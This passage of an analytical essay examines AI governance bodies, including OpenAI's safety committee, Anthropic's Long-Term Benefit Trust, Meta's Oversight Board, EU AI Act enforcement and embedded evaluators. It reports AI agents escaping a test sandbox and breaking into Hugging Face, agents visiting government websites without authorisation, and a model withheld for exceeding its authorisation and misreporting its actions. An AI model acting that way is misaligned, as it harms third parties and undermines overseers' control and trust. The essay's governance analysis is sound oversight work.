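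The committee's members all have other work, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it still had no chief executive in September. Calvin had told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff, but ten months later he and others signed the report saying that it had no known staff.

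The committee might have helpers whom OpenAI has never mentioned. It also receives briefings from the company's safety teams, who know far more about the models than a few outside employees could. But these teams work for the managers whose plans the committee reviews. In the earlier model of approval in ignorance, a proposer may do better by keeping a reviewer uninformed.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders of its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Under either account, most of what the committee learns about severe risks could pass through one executive.

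The non-profit Foundation seems to have the right to fix the staffing problem. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A staff shortage would therefore suggest that the board has not insisted on getting more staff, perhaps because nine of its 11 members are also responsible for the company's budget.

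Testifying in Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was an odd description of the non-profit, since it has the right to halt the company's releases. But he was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the committee's role.

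### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain, which sets out these dates, could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the warnings.

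The committee's power over releases, its best documented, was of little use here because the models were still in testing. Its formal remit also covers the safety of model development, so it could have asked to hear about such tests. But a committee that is mainly briefed before launches might learn nothing in June about a problem with a model due out in September. A rule requiring a safety case (a written argument that the risks are acceptable) before training starts would involve the committee earlier.

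If managers never told the committee about the warnings, staff should be required to report incidents to it, and it may need its own access to the records. If the committee knew about them and let the tests continue, its members either misjudged the risk or avoided a confrontation, and better reporting would not have helped. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose which of these happened.

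The coalition also rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission. The incident is weak evidence for that charge because staff who cared only about safety could still have underestimated the agents, and no public evidence shows that directors put money first.

OpenAI said in July that the committee would oversee its investigation. This should give the committee a full account, but the committee will also be judging a failure in practices it was supposed to supervise. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

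### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* says researchers at the company had voiced the concerns. Neither report mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

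The simplest reading is that managers made the decision themselves. They had strong reasons to be careful. A week earlier OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and visited government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day.

The committee would have contributed to the delay under two other explanations. It may have asked for the delay and let the company announce it, which would fit its habit of confidentiality. Or managers may have held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions predicts. Christiano had joined only 19 days earlier, which may have made a refusal seem more likely, but so much else changed that September that the timing is very weak evidence.

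A message from the committee asking for a delay, or a memo in which a manager predicted its objection, would show that the committee influenced the decision. Without such evidence, management should get the credit, though that wouldn't count against the committee if it agreed with the decision.

### A letter from three dismissed employees

In early October 2026 the committee received a complaint directly from three safety researchers OpenAI had just fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They said they wrote to the committee and two advisory groups because these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

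OpenAI said it had fired the three for mishandling "sensitive" information, according to a headline beside The Standard's article *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for US$30b funding round*. AI Central's newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026) adds that they left after an investigation into the sharing of technical designs with an outside safety organisation.

In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies so that people can keep checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.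 He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang's case was different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

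The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what the rules allowed, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing the rules and the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, which could help competitors or hackers. But the three argue that the sudden dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, the committee is less able to check what managers tell it, even if every dismissal was justified, because employees who speak freely are one of its few ways to do so.

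The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion with outside safety researchers and write clear rules for it.

OpenAI has since acted on the first. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin evaluating OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. Altman had promised such access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the announcement is poor evidence that the letter or the committee changed anything. The assessors could still help the committee a great deal if they report to it directly.

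### The first mission report

The California agreement also requires the company to publish at least one report a year showing progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September 2026, but expected the first soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. It is unclear whether one has appeared since.

The coalition wants the report to list every time the committee delayed a release or required safety measures, and to describe how managers informed it of incidents and how much money and staff it has. The agreement doesn't require any of this, so OpenAI could comply with a report on medical research and charitable grants that never mentions the committee.

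## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It can't stop a model's release, a power that OpenAI's safety committee has, though that committee doesn't choose OpenAI's directors.

### A stockholder with no financial stake

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects against profit. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this legal form was not enough because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

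The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means that its trustees pursue a stated aim instead of managing the trust for particular people, such as someone's children. They must make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

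The trust is designed to have five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If they neglect the trust's purpose, the company can sue to enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and his co-authors do not mention anyone who could sue on the public's behalf.

### What the trust can and can't do

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him and remove any who were not. They would have to block a model release the same way, and directors can disagree with the trustees who chose them.

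The trust has a right to advance notice of some decisions. Before the share sale, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Notice gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, but not the power to block a decision.

Most of the known duties to consult fall on the trustees. They must consult the company on certain key matters and consider the views of its directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. Managers therefore have a say in who oversees them, which could lead to the kind of bargaining over directors described earlier, although the trustees do not have to follow the company's advice.

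The trustees can also ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task. Anthropic may withhold some of these, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid effort clearly disproportionate to the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but the trustees' access depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets them.

The clearest consent right that loops describes protects the trust itself. Under the charter in force in early October 2026, nobody could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without consent from both the trust and large majorities of several other classes of stockholder.

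### The record of appointments

Anthropic planned to let the trust elect more of the board in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money. It promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. In mid-2024 the trust could elect one of five directors. That was due to rise to two in July and three in November, according to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical LessWrong post.

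| Date | Change | Trust's directors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 |

Anthropic's announcement did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust.

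On this schedule, the trust took about ten months to fill its second seat and fifteen to fill its third. In April 2026, Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust four of the board's seven seats, and Anthropic announced that the trust's directors were now a majority. The majority lasted less than six weeks, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

The seat was still empty on 7 October, and it is unclear whether the trust has filled it since. The trust's directors can outvote the other three when all four of the trust's seats are filled, but with one empty, the same disagreement ends in a three-to-three tie. The October charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He could have decided a tied vote on releasing a model, though presumably not one on his own dismissal.

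Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", a term that includes vacant seats.

Unlike the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, the trust can fill the empty seat itself, and it has one fewer vote on the board until it does. The trustees may have been searching carefully, or waiting for the share sale to settle the new rules. Still, loops was right to urge them to hurry, since they could easily remove a director they came to regret.

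### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year:

- Neil Buddy Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who still chairs the trust;
- Kanika Bahl, of the development charity Evidence Action;
- Jason Matheny, of the research organisation RAND;
- Zach Robinson, of the charity Effective Ventures US;
- Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in 2026.

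Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, followed in January 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October 2026.

Christiano was the only one of the original five known mainly for technical research on AI safety, and none of these three newcomers became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and experience running institutions may be more useful for that than experience testing models. But when Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it described the trust's role as both selecting directors and advising the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of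 AI, and giving good advice about risks takes more technical knowledge than choosing a sound director.

The directors could make up for what the trustees lack. In October, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan has relevant experience, since he comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. But neither man is an AI specialist, so the committee probably relies heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain what a model can do.

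### The share sale

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November and set the share price on 18 November. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The company now has five classes of common stock:

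| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
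| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors through its single Class T share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders can choose the other three regardless of what the public investors want, because electing them is a general matter.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The founders also own ordinary shares, and the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. If the founders all vote the same way, they therefore control somewhat more than 50.1 percent of the total vote.

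The trust's power to elect most of the board has one effect that favours the managers. Because of it, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the chief executive's sister and also chairs the board. The trust still has the final say over the four directors it elects, but a manager now helps run the search for candidates.

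### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its powers:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree. This was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

Anthropic called the third route a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust's powers grew, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the figures.

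The lawyers also wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment rules. But loops found nothing in the charter of September 2026 that let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, so outsiders could not check this. The charter also refers to a voting agreement that the trust seems to have joined. That agreement was also unpublished and might limit whom the trust can appoint.

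The prospectus may have changed these rules. Mowshowitz, who wrote a long commentary on the filing, interprets it to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The prospectus's cover page says that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which leaves room for exceptions, and that employees' shares vote on "certain limited matters", which it doesn't list. It gives no rule for overruling the trust, so his claim is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed until someone identifies the exact clause and its threshold.

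If the old failsafe instead survives, requires 75 percent of all votes and counts the founders' special share, the founders would start with 50.1 percent. They would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes, some of which they already own. If the threshold were 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes. Other investors could not reach either threshold without the founders, because all the Class A shares carry only 49.9 percent of the vote.

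Under either set of rules, outside investors would find it much harder to remove the trust than before the share sale. But any override would need the founders' support, and two of them run the company. If those two disagreed with the trustees about a dangerous model, they could help override the trust that was meant to restrain them. The need for employees' support would make an override difficult if many employees shared the trustees' concerns, but would be a weak obstacle if they sided with management, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

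The prospectus also provides for the end of the special shares. Once most of the co-founders have left and their Class F share has ended, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, The Standard reports. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If the trust's own share ended or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but nobody with a duty to the mission would be choosing a majority of the board.

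### Is the trust's power real?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In the comments, one reader reasoned that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust or the employees to prevent a long pause in AI development, because otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that investors might think a pause unlikely, or accept the risk for a high expected return.

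According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus for the share sale warned buyers that they could not outvote the founders or the trust, and that the interests of both might differ from theirs. Investors still paid more than the company had first asked. So the earlier investments by large companies are weak evidence that those companies had a secret way to control the trust. They may simply have expected, like the later buyers, that the trust would not cost them much.

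The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which is the strongest part of the design. A trustee doesn't lose money if a release is delayed by six months, whereas a founder or an employee with shares might lose a great deal. One-year terms weaken the trustees' independence a little, since a trustee who annoys the others may not be re-elected.

Anthropic's supporters can also point out that the company said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions, and that the trust would mainly deal with long-range issues and extreme events. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the trustees have never forced a public confrontation. It doesn't explain the slow appointments, because filling a board seat is routine work that doesn't depend on an emergency.

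Using the trust's power in a crisis would also be expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a delay to one model. A long halt would be much harder to sustain, and directors who ordered one would face pressure from lenders, suppliers and staff. The trustees might hesitate to cause such losses, even though they wouldn't bear them.

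Supporters point out that the trustees meet often, and by one account they influenced Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. If that account is right, it is the best evidence of the trust's latent power, because Anthropic changed a plan after hearing from overseers who had no formal veto. But the account comes from an unnamed source, and Anthropic's managers had their own reasons to be careful with a model that could help criminals break into computers. They might have limited its release whatever the trustees thought.

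Frequent meetings show that the trustees are engaged, but not that anyone follows their advice. As with OpenAI's committee, a dated record of a plan that changed because of the trustees would be much better evidence of their influence. The trust could publish such a record, with the technical details removed, along with its trust agreement.

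## Other oversight bodies for AI

Few other bodies that oversee AI have as much formal power as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, and most can only advise, investigate or publish. Useful points of comparison are who can start an action, what happens if the body does nothing, who can remove it or its members, and what it has done so far.

| Body | Who can start an action | If it does nothing | Who can remove it | Record |
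|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Google | Projects go ahead | Google | Never met |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | The reviewers | Projects go ahead | DeepMind | Two annual reports |
| Axon's ethics board | Mostly Axon, by consulting it | Products go ahead | Axon | Changed one product; most members resigned |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Users who appeal, or Meta | Meta's decision stands | Trustees, for misconduct; Meta can also end its funding | Binding rulings on posts, over 300 recommendations |
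| EU scientific panel | The panel | The Commission can still act | The Commission, by not renewing terms | No publicly known alert |
| European Commission | The Commission | Models stay on sale | European Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Two sets of information requests |
| Illinois auditors | The law, every year from 2028 | The developer risks a fine | The developer, by hiring another auditor | None yet |
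| METR, inside Anthropic | METR and Anthropic | Releases go ahead | Anthropic | Began in October 2026 |

The default favours the companies almost everywhere. Only the Illinois law punishes a developer for a missing review, and even there the developer's models stay on sale.

### Panels that companies created

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, largely over her views on transgender rights. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met, so there is no way to tell from this case whether Google would have followed its advice.

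DeepMind Health's reviewers lasted longer. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google, was building an app to warn hospital staff about kidney injuries, and a hospital trust had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2016 DeepMind invited a panel of public figures to inspect its health work and publish an annual report. The reviewers could question staff and hire outside experts, but they couldn't stop a project. In 2018 they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its ties to Google's parent company. That November DeepMind announced that the app's team would move into Google, and the panel closed as part of the change.

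Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for police, set up an ethics board in 2018. A year later it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. The board could not have forced Axon to follow the advice, so this is a fairly good example of influence without formal power, although Axon also had its own doubts about the technology.

In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. Weeks later a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced, without waiting for the board's advice, a much larger plan to put such drones in schools. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

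The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote had not, probably because they embarrassed the company in public, but members could resign only once. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition, three years after most of the people who had persuaded the company to hold back had left. Axon might have returned to the idea even if they had stayed, as the technology improved.

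### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, has more formal power than any of these panels. Users can appeal to it after Meta's own process has finished, Meta can refer cases, and the board chooses which to hear. Meta has promised to carry out the board's ruling on a post unless that would break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The board's charter protects members from removal over how they rule.

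Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. It did not ask the board for an opinion first. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty and called on Meta to assess their effect on human rights, but it could not reverse them.

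Meta did consult the board about the next step. In November 2025 it asked for advice on expanding beyond the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the board replied the following March and did not tell Meta to halt. It recommended that Meta exclude repressive regimes, regions at war and countries approaching major elections, or proceed there with great caution. If Meta dropped plans to launch in some of these countries as a result, that would be good evidence of the board's influence.

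Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that the board made over 300 recommendations in five years and that Meta has implemented 75 percent of them. That is a high rate for advice, but it counts a small change to a help page the same as a change to the rules on hate speech. It also can't show which changes Meta would have made anyway. The events of January 2025 suggest that the board has much less influence once Meta's leaders have made up their minds.

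The board's other weakness is its funding. Meta considered abandoning the board before allocating $13 million to keep it going until at least 2028, according to the same article. In 2022 Meta had promised $150 million, though the two sums may cover different periods and costs. This dependence gives the board a reason to avoid offending Meta, but its members still criticise the company. In October 2026 the co-chairs published a statement on protecting elections in light of Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings" (Oversight Board (2026)).

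### The EU's scientific panel and the Commission

The European Union's AI Act gives one body the power to raise an alarm and another the power to act on it. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. An alert is a reasoned warning, and the panel may send one if it suspects either of two things:

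- the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- the model is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk.

The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. The panel can raise a case itself, whereas the American pathogen review group had to wait for a referral. To get information from a company, the panel must ask the Commission to demand it.

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and no more than three may come from any one country (Corriere Comunicazioni, *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*). A member who hopes for a second term may not want to annoy the Commission. This would matter more if AI companies made the appointments, because the panel's warnings would be about those companies.

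Some members, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, work for organisations that evaluate models inside AI companies. They may learn of a danger before the Commission does, but confidentiality agreements could stop them from using what they know in an alert.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. It acts through its AI Office, and it can:

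- demand documents and other information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so;
- order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent two sets of binding requests. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries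 of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official had promised "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission then made formal demands of companies that had stayed out of the dialogue. Their response will help show whether the threat of a fine still works. If most of them now publish their summaries, it probably does. If they don't and the Commission does nothing, other providers will notice.

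Using the strongest powers could provoke the United States. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a big price. Researchers and campaigners still urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. Her concern fits the atrophy argument, which holds that each missed occasion to use a power makes it harder to use the next time.

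No qualified alert or fine against a model provider is publicly known. The lack of known alerts is weak evidence of disuse, because the Commission has to tell the member states' AI board about an alert but not the public. The lack of fines is even weaker evidence, because cases can take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. The power to fine model providers dates only from August 2026, so it is far too early to call it unused.

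### Audits under state law

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The audits apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

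Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From 2028 it must also hire an independent auditor every year:

1. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking, or insist that the auditor read the material on its premises.
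2. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules, and describes any material deviations.
3. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.
4. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

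The auditor can therefore compel a developer to show its records, but not to delay a model. The audit also checks compliance rather than safety. Developers set their own risk thresholds, so one with lax thresholds could pass by following them. The audit is still useful because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, and the Act requires developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

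The maximum first penalty in Illinois is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for the largest. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Bad publicity from a critical report may worry such a company more than the Illinois penalty. But the developer redacts the report, and even the attorney general has no express right under the audit rules to see the full version.

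The Act bars financial interests between auditor and developer, and payments that depend on the audit's result. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient auditor the next year. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the client for another four years would put $8 million at risk by writing a report the developer dislikes.

California has passed two laws that could make auditors more reliable, but neither requires an AI company to hire one. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly says that no developer has to engage one or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers have one modest incentive to be audited,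 since a court may consider an audit under the law's standards as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the kind of audit it covers, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking its rules on independence. An auditor with many clients would lose more by being removed than by losing one client, so the threat of removal could counteract the pressure to be lenient. An earlier version of the bill, also set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), banned an auditor from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it, but the version that passed bans this only during the audit.

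### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

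The accord gives the auditor no right to particular records and the committee no right to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also lets the companies choose their own auditors and agree on standards among themselves. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a harsher law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing", which makes the threat of a law less credible for now.

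The accord could still make a difference at a company that previously had no outside evaluator or safety committee. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees of this kind, so their main new commitment is to outside evaluation, which both had promised earlier that month.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access like an employee's but belongs to another organisation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

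Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR this access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings and can only require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

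Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. An evaluator that needs approval gives outsiders much less protection, because if it publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic kept the findings private.

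OpenAI moved more slowly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it was still "finalizing contracts" in October, a month before it named its assessors. Reuters reported in October that both companies had first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Publication rights are therefore a better measure of these arrangements than the number of evaluators a company names.

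METR has already used its ability to publish criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected that a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end their relationship, though by then Anthropic also had a public promise to keep.

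Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is in a weaker position. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from a critical report than METR does, though its specialists may be as capable.

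Non-profits can depend on the companies too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. The gift doesn't discredit the findings, which embarrassed OpenAI, but a company could refuse such help in a later investigation.

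Even a fully independent evaluator may not know enough to judge a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse when several AI systems work together. A favourable report could reflect a safe model or a poor test, so readers need to know what the evaluators could not check. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish without long delays and disclose any limits on their access.

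## Rules meant to keep a power in use

If an overseer does nothing, an AI company can usually go ahead. Rule-makers can try to prevent this by requiring the overseer to act at fixed times, or by counting its inaction as a refusal. The US Congress took the first approach in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires Congress itself to act at fixed times.

### A duty to consider every emergency

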